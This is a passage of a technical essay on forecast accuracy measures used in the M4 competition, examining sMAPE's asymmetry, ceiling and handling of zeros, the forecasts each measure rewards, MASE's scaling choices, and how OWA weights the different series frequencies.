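The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost equal to its input when the input is small and levels off towards 1 when it is large. The formula depends only on the size of $d$, not its sign, so a ratio and its inverse always score the same. Forecasts of 110 and 90 score differently when the actual value is 100, because 110 is 1.1 times 100 but 100 is 1.11 times 90, which makes 90 the larger miss by ratio. The low forecast that scores the same as 110 is about 90.9.

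Tofallis recommends replacing MAPE with the logarithm of the ratio. The table compares 100 times the absolute value of that logarithm with the other two measures.

| Forecast wrong by a factor of | Log ratio × 100 | sMAPE term | MAPE term if too high | MAPE term if too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 40.5 | 40.0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 69.3 | 66.7% | 100% | 50% |
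| 10 | 230.3 | 163.6% | 900% | 90% |
| 100 | 460.5 | 196.0% | 9,900% | 99% |

For errors up to about a factor of two, sMAPE nearly equals the log ratio. For larger errors, sMAPE grows much more slowly than the log ratio.

Kreinovich and colleagues overlooked the effect of this flattening when they tried to explain why the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is often a good way to combine two forecasts. Of all the numbers between the two forecasts, the geometric mean has the highest total sMAPE against them, not the lowest, as they claimed. For 100 and 400, the geometric mean is 200, which scores 66.7% against each, or 133.3% in total. Choosing 100 scores 0% against the first and 120% against the second, for a total of 120%. In their proof, they found the point where the slope is zero but did not check whether it is a minimum or a maximum.

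The better kind of symmetry depends on what the forecast is for. If an unsold bicycle costs the shop as much as a missed sale, equal absolute errors in opposite directions should count equally, but under sMAPE they don't. Ratios are a more natural scale for series that grow by percentages, as most M4 series do. A shock that adds a given amount to the logarithm of such a series is about as surprising as one that subtracts it, and both result in the same sMAPE.

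### The ceiling of 200%

Because tanh never reaches 1, no term can reach 200% as long as both values are positive, so the scores of very bad forecasts bunch together just below that limit. If the shop sells 100 bicycles, a forecast of 1,000 scores 164% and a forecast of 10,000 scores 196%. The error is eleven times as large, but the score is only a fifth higher. If a method misses by a factor of 100 instead of 10 on one series in every hundred, its average rises by about 0.3 percentage points, but the difference would be far greater for a buyer who orders stock based on those forecasts.

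The limit is also useful because it prevents a few absurd forecasts from dominating an average, as a few huge percentage errors can with MAPE. In a collection of 100,000 equally weighted series, one failed forecast can add at most 0.002 percentage points to a method's overall sMAPE. NeuroBench's documentation page *sMAPE* mentions this advantage. NeuroBench is a benchmark suite for brain-inspired computing, and one of its tasks is to predict chaotic functions, on which a model's output sometimes grows without bound. With sMAPE, it is still possible to average over all the series. An average that includes such failures reflects how often a method fails badly but gives very little information about the size of the errors.

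### Zeros

When the actual value is zero and the forecast is not, the error equals the forecast and the denominator is half the forecast, so the score is always 200%. If no customer buys a pump, for example, a forecast of one pump and a forecast of a thousand both score 200%. The score is also always 200% when the forecast is zero and the actual value is not, and when the two have opposite signs.

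If the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the forecast is perfect but the formula gives 0/0. Permetrics counts this as an error of zero, while the R package on Quantargo returns "not a number". Some analysts leave such periods out of the average.

This choice can decide which forecast looks better. Suppose a shop sells one pump on each of two days out of ten and none on the other eight. A forecast of 0.2 a day, the correct average, has an error of 200% on the eight days without a sale and 133% on the two with one, for an average of 187%. A forecast of zero every day has an error of 200% on the two days with a sale. If the analyst counts the other eight days as perfect, the zero forecast averages 40% and looks far better. If the analyst leaves them out, it averages 200% and looks worse.

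Hyndman and Koehler stress that such data are common. Their examples include the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, which are sometimes zero, and the monthly returns on Disney shares, which are sometimes zero or negative. They recommend against every measure used in the first M competition and in M3, and propose MASE instead.

### Adding a constant

Multiplying a whole series and its forecasts by the same number leaves sMAPE unchanged, but adding the same number to both changes it. For example, if the actual temperature is 10 °C and the forecast is 12 °C, sMAPE is 18.2%. On the Kelvin scale, which adds 273.15 to both, sMAPE for the same forecast is 0.7%.

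The same thing can happen with sales. Suppose the bicycle shop also delivers 1,000 bicycles a month under a fixed contract, and the forecaster knows this. Actual sales become 1,090, 1,100 and 1,110, and the low forecasts become 1,080, 1,090 and 1,100. Every forecast is still 10 bicycles too low and the task is no easier, but sMAPE falls from 10.6% to 0.9%.

Castle and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a simple case. A series varies randomly around a fixed mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the Naive method forecasts one step ahead. Two independent values of such a series differ by about $1.13\,\sigma$ on average, while their own average is close to $\mu$, so the expected sMAPE is roughly

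$$113\,\frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

With a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10, the approximation gives 11.3%. With a mean of 5 it gives 22.6%, and the simulation gives 23.0%. The approximation fails when the mean is close to zero. For a mean of 0.5 it gives 226%, which is above the maximum possible sMAPE, whereas the simulated figure is 134%. Naive is equally suitable for all of these series, and its simulated MASE is the same for each.

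A low sMAPE may therefore mean only that a series' values are far above zero compared with how much they change. The M4 entry from Castle and her colleagues scored 3.05% on the daily series and 13.91% on the yearly ones, even though Naive was hardest to improve on for the daily series. The daily values changed little, relative to their level, over the 14-day horizon. Readers can use sMAPE to compare methods on the same series, but a method's scores on different kinds of series are weak evidence of where it forecasts well.

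### How much the objections matter

sMAPE has had some support. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, assessed the major accuracy measures on two statistical criteria and two that concern users. None was superior to all the others. For reporting the results of a particular method, the paper nevertheless prefers sMAPE and the mean squared error.

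Hyndman prefers MAPE to sMAPE where MAPE makes sense, and MASE otherwise, but sMAPE's lack of symmetry is not his reason. He finds the debate about symmetry not particularly useful, because whether it matters, and on which scale, depends entirely on the problem. The only advantage he sees in sMAPE is easy comparison of new methods with the published M3 results. He thinks even this is unnecessary, since the original M3 forecasts are available and anyone can calculate their errors with another measure.

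He has a good case on symmetry, since for errors of around 10%, the two meanings of symmetry lead to scores only about one percentage point apart. That gap can still matter when two methods have close scores and one tends to forecast higher. Settling the debate about symmetry would not change sMAPE's upper limit or the effect of a series' level, because neither depends on symmetry.

The objection about zeros hardly applies to M4, because all the actual values are positive and the formula never divides by zero. For positive forecasts, Armstrong's, Makridakis's and M4's versions give the same result. But a method that extends a steep decline can forecast a negative value, and M4's formula then gives 200% however far below zero the forecast is.

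## Which forecasts sMAPE rewards

When several outcomes are possible, the best single number to forecast depends on the error measure. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, illustrates this with Kolassa and Martin's example of forecasting the roll of a fair die. The table shows the average error of five forecasts over many rolls.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | MAPE | sMAPE |
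|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 52% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 61% | 47.5% |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 71% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 81% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 110% | 51.6% |

For the roll of a fair die, average squared error is lowest for a forecast of 3.5, the mean of the six faces. Any forecast from 3 to 4 minimizes average absolute error. MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 2 and sMAPE for a forecast of 4, although someone who forecasts 2 or 4 knows no more about dice than someone who forecasts 3.5.

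### Means, medians and weighted medians

Squared error rewards the mean, and absolute error rewards the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Raising a forecast by one unit reduces the absolute error by one for each outcome above the new forecast and increases it by one for each outcome below the old one. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the average absolute error while more than half of the outcomes lie above it, and stops doing so at the median. MASE divides the absolute errors by a number that depends only on the series' history, so it also rewards the median.

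The best point forecast depends on the error measure. The best forecast under absolute error or MASE matches the best one under squared error only if the distribution of outcomes is symmetric, and MAPE rewards yet another forecast. Kolassa makes this argument in an invited commentary on M4, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), and restates it in *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*.

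MAPE divides each error by the outcome $y$, so moving the forecast by one unit changes the percentage error in proportion to $1/y$. The best forecast under MAPE is therefore the median of the outcomes weighted by $1/y$. For the die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to 2.45. The first two weights add up to 1.5, more than half the total, so the weighted median is 2.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives this result as part of a general rule. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome makes the weights proportional to $y$, and the best forecast is then too high rather than too low. In three business surveys that Gneiting collected, conducted between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors, while at most 10% used squared errors.

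He then simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows how the values arise and forecasts the true mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the lowest percentage error by a wide margin. The optimist has the lowest error when the errors are divided by the forecast.

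The statistician can beat both of them on every measure by choosing a different forecast for each measure. For absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which is 0.455 times the mean here and lowers the error to 0.86. Gneiting did not include sMAPE, but the forecast that minimizes sMAPE for these data is about 0.7 times the mean, between the median and the mean.

### The weights behind sMAPE

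For a positive outcome $y$ and a positive forecast $f$, the sMAPE term is $2|y-f|/(y+f)$, times 100. Its slope shows what happens when the forecaster raises $f$ slightly:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f}\,\frac{2|y-f|}{y+f}=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{4y}{(y+f)^2} & \text{if } f<y\\[2ex] +\dfrac{4y}{(y+f)^2} & \text{if } f>y\end{cases}$$

The score improves for each outcome above the forecast and worsens for each outcome below it, in both cases in proportion to $y/(y+f)^2$. At the best forecast, the two effects balance:

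$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y}{(y+f)^2}\,;\;y<f\right]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y}{(y+f)^2}\,;\;y>f\right]$$

The best forecast is therefore a median of the outcomes, weighted by $y/(y+f)^2$. These weights depend on the forecast itself, so the forecaster must try values of $f$ until the weighted median equals $f$. For the die, a forecast of 3 puts 51% of the weight on higher faces, so raising the forecast lowers the expected sMAPE. A forecast of 4 puts 46% of the weight on lower faces and 36% on higher ones. Neither side has more than half, so 4 is the weighted median.

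An outcome's weight depends only on its ratio to the forecast and is largest when the two are equal. An outcome twice or half the forecast has 89% of the largest weight, one that differs by a factor of ten has 33%, and one that differs by a factor of 100 has 4%. Extreme outcomes, high or low, therefore have little influence on the best forecast.

A forecast can meet the balance condition without minimizing the expected sMAPE. With two equally likely outcomes, such as 100 and 400, the condition holds at their geometric mean, 200, which is the worst forecast between them. A forecaster therefore has to check that a solution is a minimum.

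### Outcomes that grow by percentages

The weights cause no bias when the outcome is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The outcome is then as likely to be at least twice the median as it is to be at most half the median. Since sMAPE depends only on the size of the log ratio, misses in the two directions cancel out, and the best forecast is the ordinary median. The same is true whenever the distribution of the logarithm is symmetric with a single peak.

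The next table compares the measures for a lognormal outcome with a median of 100. The outcome's logarithm has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$, so about two thirds of the outcomes lie between 74 and 135.

| Measure | Best forecast | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$ (the mean) | 104.6 |
| Absolute error and MASE | $e^{\mu}$ (the median) | 100 |
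| sMAPE | $e^{\mu}$ (the median) | 100 |
| MAPE | $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$ | 91.4 |
| Error divided by forecast | $e^{\mu+\sigma^2}$ | 109.4 |

This is an advantage of sMAPE over MAPE, which would reward a forecaster here for going almost 9% below the median. It is relevant to M4 because most of the series grow by percentages with roughly normal disturbances. Occasional large shocks do not shift the best forecast if they are about equally likely in both directions. For these series, sMAPE and MASE reward the same forecast, so an entrant does not have to choose between them.

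### Noisy forecasts of a stable series

The result is less favourable when the forecasts themselves contain noise. Castle and colleagues studied a series that varies around a fixed mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which Naive forecasts one step ahead. They asked whether adding the same amount to every forecast would improve the score, and found that sMAPE is lowest when that amount is roughly

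$$\beta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

They tested this approximation on 100,000 simulated series with a standard deviation of 1 and histories of 15 observations. The table shows the amount that minimises each measure. The last column is for MAAPE, a variant of MAPE that limits the effect of large errors by taking the arctangent of each percentage error.

| Mean of the series | Approximation for sMAPE | sMAPE | MAPE | MASE | MAAPE |
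|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.100 | −0.279 | −0.006 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.923 | −0.932 | −0.006 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.573 | −1.640 | −0.006 | −0.109 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.198 | −0.222 | −0.006 | −0.159 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.093 | −0.108 | −0.006 | −0.100 |

Forecasters can lower their sMAPE by raising their forecasts and their MAPE by reducing them, while making almost no change is best for MASE. When the values have a mean of 2, subtracting 1.64 from every forecast minimises MAPE. The approximation for sMAPE is close for means of 2 or more, but it fails for a mean of 0.5, where many of the values are negative.

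When the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 scores better under sMAPE than one of 90. This asymmetry, which Goodwin and Lawton described, does not by itself show that forecasting high improves the score, because the comparison takes the outcome as known. Suppose a forecaster knows only that outcomes are normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and gives the same forecast every time. The best forecast under sMAPE is then about 100.1, so forecasting high gains almost nothing. If the forecaster uses Naive instead, the best adjustment according to the formula is to add 4 to every forecast.

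Raising a forecast affects sMAPE in two ways. It increases the denominator, which by itself lowers every score, and it changes the error, which grows where the forecast was too high and shrinks where it was too low. A fixed forecast is too high when the outcome is low, and a low outcome also makes the denominator small. The errors that grow are therefore divided by smaller numbers than the errors that shrink, which almost exactly cancels the benefit of the larger denominator.

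The Naive forecast varies as much as the outcome. When it is too high, the cause is as likely to be a high last observation as a low outcome, so the denominator is no smaller than usual. Raising the forecast makes these errors worse, but they count no more than the others, so the gain from a larger denominator remains. More generally, if the forecast and the outcome vary independently around the same mean, with normally distributed deviations that are small relative to it, the best amount to add to the forecast is the variance of the forecasts divided by the mean. This is zero for a fixed forecast and $\sigma^2/\mu$ for Naive.

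In the example with a mean of 100, adding 4 (a fifth of a standard deviation) to every Naive forecast improves sMAPE only from about 23.0% to 22.8%.

Series that vary around a fixed level are also rare in M4. In preparing their own entry, Castle and her colleagues treated only 1.5% of yearly, 4% of quarterly and 6% of monthly series this way, and almost none at the other frequencies. Most M4 series behave more like random walks, in which the next value is the last one plus a new disturbance. The last value is known, so only the outcome is uncertain, and raising a Naive forecast gains almost nothing. Other methods add noise when they estimate their parameters. If that noise amounts to 5% of a series' level, the rule gives an increase of 0.25% in the forecasts, which would barely change the score.

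### Counts and zeros

The most serious objections concern counts, such as the number of pumps a shop sells in a day. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, calls sMAPE "unnecessary or dangerous" and advises forecasters not to use it. He shows that sMAPE always rewards whole-number forecasts when the outcomes are counts, and that it rewards a forecast of zero if enough of the outcomes are zero.

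When the data are whole numbers, the forecast with the lowest average sMAPE is also a whole number. This is because sMAPE rises more slowly as errors grow. Between two neighbouring whole numbers, the average score therefore forms an arch when plotted against the logarithm of the forecast, and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The resulting errors can build up when forecasts are added together. Suppose a shop sells an average of 3.4 helmets a day, with daily sales following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The best daily forecast under sMAPE is 3. Over 30 days these forecasts add up to 90 helmets, but the shop should expect to sell 102.

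Suppose a pump does not sell on 60% of days, and the analyst counts a correct forecast of zero as an error of zero. Forecasting zero every day then has an error of 0% on those days and 200% on the other 40%, so its sMAPE is 80%. Forecasting a positive number every day has an error of 200% on the days without a sale, so its sMAPE is at least 120%, however accurate it is on the other days.

To compare specific forecasts, suppose the shop sells one pump on 20% of days, two on 10%, five on 10% and none on the rest, an average of 0.9 pumps a day.

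| Forecast | sMAPE | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 0.90 | 3.10 |
| 0.01 | 198.9% | 0.90 | 3.08 |
| 0.9 | 143.6% | 1.08 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 140.0% | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 141.9% | 1.70 | 3.50 |

Changing the forecast from 0 to 0.01 makes no practical difference to the shop, but it raises sMAPE from 80% to almost 199%. Only squared error is lowest for a forecast of 0.9, the average, which the shop needs to plan its total stock.

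Zero is always the best forecast under sMAPE if more than half of the outcomes are zero, and sometimes if fewer are. For example, if daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, zero is the best forecast up to an average of about 0.76 sales a day. At that average, 47% of days have no sales.

Absolute error has much the same weakness. For Poisson sales, it rewards a forecast of zero when average sales are below about 0.69 a day. *Error measures* shows this for averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, and concludes that MASE is no more useful for such data, since it is only a rescaled absolute error. Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE partly because it can be calculated even when there are zeros in the forecast period, but it can still reward a useless forecast. This part of the case against sMAPE therefore also applies to MASE, M4's other measure, although MASE does not have the jump between 0 and 0.01.

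Zero forecasts also cause problems for a company that needs its forecasts to add up. Suppose a shop stocks ten products, and each has a 40% chance of selling one unit a day, independently of the others. The best forecast under sMAPE is zero for each product but four for the shop's total.

M4 contains no zeros, so these results do not affect its rankings. They matter when people use sMAPE elsewhere, especially for retail sales, where most series can contain zeros.

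### Attempts at repair

Researchers who want to keep sMAPE for such data often change the denominator. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses sMAPE because percentages are easy to interpret and to explain to stakeholders. Its version includes a constant of 0.1, because both of its data sets contain values close to zero that make the ordinary sMAPE unstable. Such a constant makes the score depend on the units, since it has a much larger effect on sales recorded in thousands of units than on the same sales recorded in single units.

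Adding a constant to the denominator does not necessarily change which forecast is best. If an analyst adds 0.1 to the sum of the outcome and the forecast before halving it, the scores in the pump example for forecasts of 0, 0.01 and 1 become 75%, 85% and 129%. The score no longer jumps next to zero, but a forecast of zero still scores best. With this formula, zero is the best forecast whenever more than half of the outcomes are zero, whatever the size of the constant.

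In *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (2025), Smyl proposed msMAPE, another attempt to repair sMAPE, for data without negative values. Kolassa called for simulations in his reply, *Know Your Errors!* (2025). The most useful of these for a sparse series would compare a forecast of zero with a forecast of the true average, as in the pump example. A measure that gives a better score to the forecast of zero will mislead a shop that has to order stock, even if its formula never divides by zero.

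### How entrants adapt to the measure

Gneiting argues that organisers should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean. If entrants know the measure, they can build their methods around it.

In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) describes how he chose a training loss for his M4 method. The training loss is the measure of error that a neural network is trained to reduce. He noted that sMAPE and MASE both rescale absolute errors. His method had already rescaled each series before the network received it, so he expected the plain absolute error to work. But when he withheld the last values of the histories and tested his forecasts against them, the forecasts tended to be too high.

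He corrected this with the pinball loss, which charges different rates for errors in the two directions:

$$L=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-f) & \text{if } y\ge f\\ (1-\tau)\,(f-y) & \text{if } f>y\end{cases}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median. If $\tau$ is 0.45, a forecast that is 10 too low has a loss of 4.5, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 5.5. The best forecast is then the 45th percentile, which the outcome has a 45% chance of falling below. Smyl used 0.50 for yearly series, 0.45 for quarterly, 0.47 for weekly, and 0.49 for monthly, daily and hourly. For normally distributed outcomes, 0.45 lowers the best forecast by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and 0.49 by about a fortieth.

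Smyl thought the upward bias probably arose because the network worked with logarithms while the competition measured errors on the original scale. He may have been seeing the effect of random errors that are symmetric in the logarithm but lopsided when converted back. For example, errors of 0.2 in either direction turn a forecast of 100 into 122 or 82, which average 102. A network that had learned the median perfectly would need no correction, because taking logarithms does not move a median. Either way, Smyl was correcting a fault in his model rather than exploiting sMAPE, which tends to reward noisy forecasts for being slightly too high.

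Castle and her colleagues also forecast logarithms and converted the results back, but they left out the usual correction that turns the median into the mean. Leaving it out suited both of M4's measures. In the lognormal example above, the correction would have raised the forecast from 100 to 104.6 and made sMAPE worse by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Training methods to minimise different errors can distort comparisons between them. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) criticise researchers who report absolute errors but train only their own method to minimise them, while the competing methods minimise squared errors. Part of the new method's advantage may then come from forecasting the median when its competitors forecast the mean.

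The effect may usually be small. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which the choice of measure made only small differences to the ranking of methods. This suggests that a method with a large lead in accuracy would usually keep it under another measure, but a quarter of a point could still decide the order of two close entries.

A competition entrant who tunes a method to minimise sMAPE will get the forecasts that sMAPE rewards, even without intending to bias them. In an opinion piece for Foresight (2025), Patrick Bower argues that other factors influence forecasters' behaviour far more than a measure's asymmetry does, and he may be right about people in companies.

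## MASE, OWA and the weight each series carries

MASE, the other half of M4's score, compares the errors of a forecast with past changes in the same series. For a history of $T$ observations and a horizon of $H$,

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The numerator of MASE is the average absolute error of the forecasts. The denominator is the average absolute difference between each past value and the value $m$ periods before it. This equals the average error, over the past data, of a forecast that always repeats the value from $m$ periods earlier.

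For monthly data $m$ is 12. In January, February and March of year 2, the bicycle shop's sales differed from those of a year earlier by 5, 5 and 20, so the scale is 10. The forecasts of 80, 90 and 100 were each 10 too low, which gives a MASE of 1. Forecasts 10 too high would also score 1. The Naive method forecasts 80 every month, so its errors are 10, 20 and 30 and its MASE is 2. If the shop had also delivered 1,000 bicycles under contract every month, none of these scores would change, because the extra 1,000 cancels out of every difference.

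### The case for MASE

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple methods to three real series, which were the lubricant sales, the Disney returns and a series from M3. Of the measures they compared, only MASE gave usable values for all three. The M3 series has no zeros, but some of its consecutive values are equal. Naive's error is zero in those periods, so measures that divide each error by Naive's error for the same period can't be calculated. MASE divides by Naive's average absolute error over the whole history, so it fails only if all the values in that history are equal.

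Hyndman and Koehler interpret a MASE of 2 to mean that the forecast errors are about twice as large as Naive's past one-step errors. M4's forecasts reach up to 48 periods ahead, and errors usually grow with the horizon, so a value above 1 does not show that a method is worse than Naive.

Franses (2015) gives a statistical argument for MASE in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*. A common test of whether two methods are equally accurate divides the average difference between their errors by its standard deviation. The test works only if the errors have a finite mean and variance. In 10,000 simulated comparisons, Franses found that the test worked for scaled errors but not for symmetric percentage errors. However, he calculated the symmetric percentage errors with Makridakis's 1993 formula, which has no upper limit. M4's formula has an upper limit, so the mean and variance are always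 finite and the objection does not apply.

### The history and the lag

Published formulas for MASE differ. *From Similarity to Superiority* (2024), a neural network paper that reports results on M4, prints a denominator that sums over the forecast horizon instead of the history. Under this formula, the scale for a monthly M4 series would come from only six differences between withheld values, and the bicycle shop, with a horizon of three months, would have no differences to use.

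The organisers' code uses only the history. In the adapted version in *R/benchmarks.R*, the function for MASE receives the history separately from the outcomes and averages the differences within it. Castle and colleagues' formula also uses only the history. The formula in *From Similarity to Superiority* may be only a misprint, but anyone who programs it as printed will get scores that aren't comparable with M4's.

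The value of $m$ also matters. The description of the M4 Competition repository identifies it with the "Frequency" variable in the data files. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) lists the values: 12 for monthly series, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly, and 1 for yearly, weekly and daily. Castle and colleagues had used 52 for weekly series in their own model and learned the competition's values only after it ended.

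The lag $m$ has a large effect on the size of MASE. If a series is a random walk without a trend, the average distance it moves in $h$ periods is proportional to $\sqrt h$. Naive's expected MASE is then roughly the average of $\sqrt1,\sqrt2,\dots,\sqrt H$, divided by $\sqrt m$.

| Frequency | Lag $m$ | Horizon $H$ | Approximate MASE of Naive on a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 6 | 1.8 |
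| Quarterly | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Monthly | 12 | 18 | 0.85 |
| Weekly | 1 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Daily | 1 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Hourly | 24 | 48 | 0.96 |

Naive is the best possible method for all of these series, yet its MASE is three times as high for daily data as for monthly data. A lag of 52 would reduce the weekly figure from 2.5 to 0.35, but it would leave little data for scaling some series. The shortest weekly history has 80 observations, which would give only 28 differences.

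### Weaknesses of MASE

MASE can be very large if a series' past values hardly change. Suppose a yearly licence fee was 100 for ten years and 101 for the next ten. Only one of the 19 yearly changes was nonzero, so the scale is 1/19. If the fee then rises to 111 and stays there, Naive's forecast of 101 is 10 too low each year. The forecast's sMAPE is 9.4%, but its MASE is 190. Naive2's average MASE in M4 is 1.91, so this one series would count as much as about a hundred typical ones.

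If a series' history repeats exactly from season to season, the scale is zero and MASE is infinite. Castle and colleagues set MASE to zero in these cases, which treats every forecast of those series as perfect. The code in *R/benchmarks.R* has no such rule, so one of these series could make a method's overall average infinite. M4's published averages are finite, so either the data contain no such series or the organisers handled them separately.

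A less obvious problem affects series that grow by percentages, as most M4 series do. Their absolute changes grow along with their level, so recent changes are larger than the historical average. For a series that grows by an average factor of $g$ per period, Castle and colleagues derive an approximate MASE for Naive one step ahead:

$$\text{MASE}\approx\frac{g^{T}}{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}g^{\,t-1}}$$

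With growth of 5% a year, this gives 1.4 for a history of 15 years, 2.0 for 30 years, 3.2 for 60 and 5.0 for 100. The percentage error is the same in every case.

Their simulated yearly series show the same effect. A revised version of their M4 method scored an sMAPE of 13.87% and a MASE of 3.22 on 28-year histories. On 250-year histories, of which the method used only the last 40 years, it scored an sMAPE of 14.00% and a MASE of 16.62. The percentage error barely changed, but MASE was five times as high because its scale included two centuries of much smaller changes. Yearly histories in M4 range from 13 to 835 observations, so a long, growing series can have far more influence on a method's average MASE than a short one.

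### How OWA combines the two measures

Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) report in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* that the organisers found a correlation of about 0.90 between sMAPE and MASE. The two can still rank methods differently, so the organisers combined them in OWA. The published results also include both components, according to the University of Nicosia.

Averaging the two measures also reduces the effect of each one's faults, but does not remove it. sMAPE has an upper limit, so the licence fee could not dominate it, and MASE does not depend on how far a series is above zero.

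Entries with close scores can rank differently on sMAPE and MASE. The rank correlation between median sMAPE and median MASE works out at 0.71 for the ten best entries, using the medians that Egrioglu and Fildes give. The entry from Maciej Pawlikowski's team at ProLogistica Soft ranks first on median MASE but sixth on median sMAPE.

Egrioglu and Fildes also rank the ten entries by average score, but they print the same order for sMAPE and MASE, which must be a mistake. That order puts the entry by Srihari Jaganathan and Prakash ahead of the one by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues on both measures, which would give Jaganathan and Prakash the better OWA too. But they came fourth, and Montero-Manso and colleagues came second.

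To calculate OWA, the organisers averaged a method's errors over the horizon of each series and then over all 100,000 series. An hourly series with 48 forecasts therefore counts as one series, just like a yearly series with six. They then divided by Naive2's averages:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

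For example, Castle and her colleagues submitted a method called Card. Averaging its scores across frequencies, weighted by the number of series in each, gives an overall sMAPE of 11.92% and an overall MASE of 1.625. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* gives 13.56% and 1.91 for Naive2. Dividing Card's scores by Naive2's gives ratios of 0.879 and 0.851, which average to 0.865, the OWA that Castle and her colleagues report.

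*Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* follows the organisers in describing an OWA of 0.89 as about 11% more accurate than Naive2. This convenient shorthand mixes two kinds of error, so a method can have an OWA below 1 and still be worse than Naive2 on one of the measures. An increase of one percentage point in sMAPE cancels out a fall of 0.14 in MASE because those amounts are the same fraction of Naive2's scores. Researchers still use OWA to evaluate new methods, as in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

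### How much each frequency counts

Each series counts once in the averages, but series with larger errors contribute more to the total. The next table shows how much of Card's score comes from each frequency.

| Frequency | Share of series | sMAPE | Share of total sMAPE | MASE | Share of total MASE | Share of OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23.0% | 13.91 | 26.8% | 3.26 | 46.1% | 36.3% |
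| Quarterly | 24.0% | 10.00 | 20.1% | 1.16 | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Monthly | 48.0% | 12.78 | 51.4% | 0.93 | 27.5% | 39.7% |
| Weekly | 0.4% | 6.73 | 0.2% | 2.30 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Daily | 4.2% | 3.05 | 1.1% | 3.28 | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Hourly | 0.4% | 8.91 | 0.3% | 0.80 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Yearly series are less than a quarter of the data but account for almost half of Card's total MASE, while monthly series are almost half of the data and account for little more than a quarter of the total. Most of this difference comes from the lag used in the scale. For both yearly and monthly series, the scale is the average change over one year, but the yearly forecasts reach six years ahead and the monthly forecasts only a year and a half.

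Daily series' share of total MASE is about eight times their share of total sMAPE. Their values change little relative to their level, which keeps sMAPE low, but MASE divides the errors by the average change over a single day, which is also small.

These weights determine which improvements help an entrant most. Reducing Card's yearly errors by 10% would have lowered its OWA by 0.031, while the same reduction in its hourly errors would have lowered it by only 0.0002.

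After the competition, Castle and colleagues tested THIMA.log, a simple relative of the Theta method. On hourly series its sMAPE was 18.41%, twice Card's, and its MASE was 2.50, three times Card's. It was also worse on weekly series. But its overall OWA was 0.865, the same as Card's, mainly because it was slightly better on yearly series. A company forecasting hourly electricity demand would still find the two methods very different.

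### The order of averaging

The organisers calculated OWA once, from the overall averages. An analyst could instead calculate a ratio for each series and average the ratios. *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023), a study of ways to combine forecasts, defines both the official OWA and a version for single series.

The two approaches can disagree about whether a method is better than Naive2. Suppose that on one series Naive2 has an sMAPE of 1% and a new method has 2%, while on another Naive2 has 20% and the new method has 15%. The ratios are 2 and 0.75, which average 1.375, so the new method seems much worse. But its total error is 17 compared with Naive2's 21, a ratio of 0.81, which makes it seem better.

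Averaging ratios can make each of two methods look worse than the other. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, give the example of a method whose error is half the benchmark's on one series and double on another. The average ratio is 1.25, so the method looks worse. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the average is again 1.25, so the original benchmark looks worse. A ratio of totals can't produce this contradiction. It also avoids dividing by Naive2's error on a single series, which may be close to zero. The organisers similarly described OWA as "more indicative and robust than typical relative measures" (quoted by Egrioglu and Fildes).

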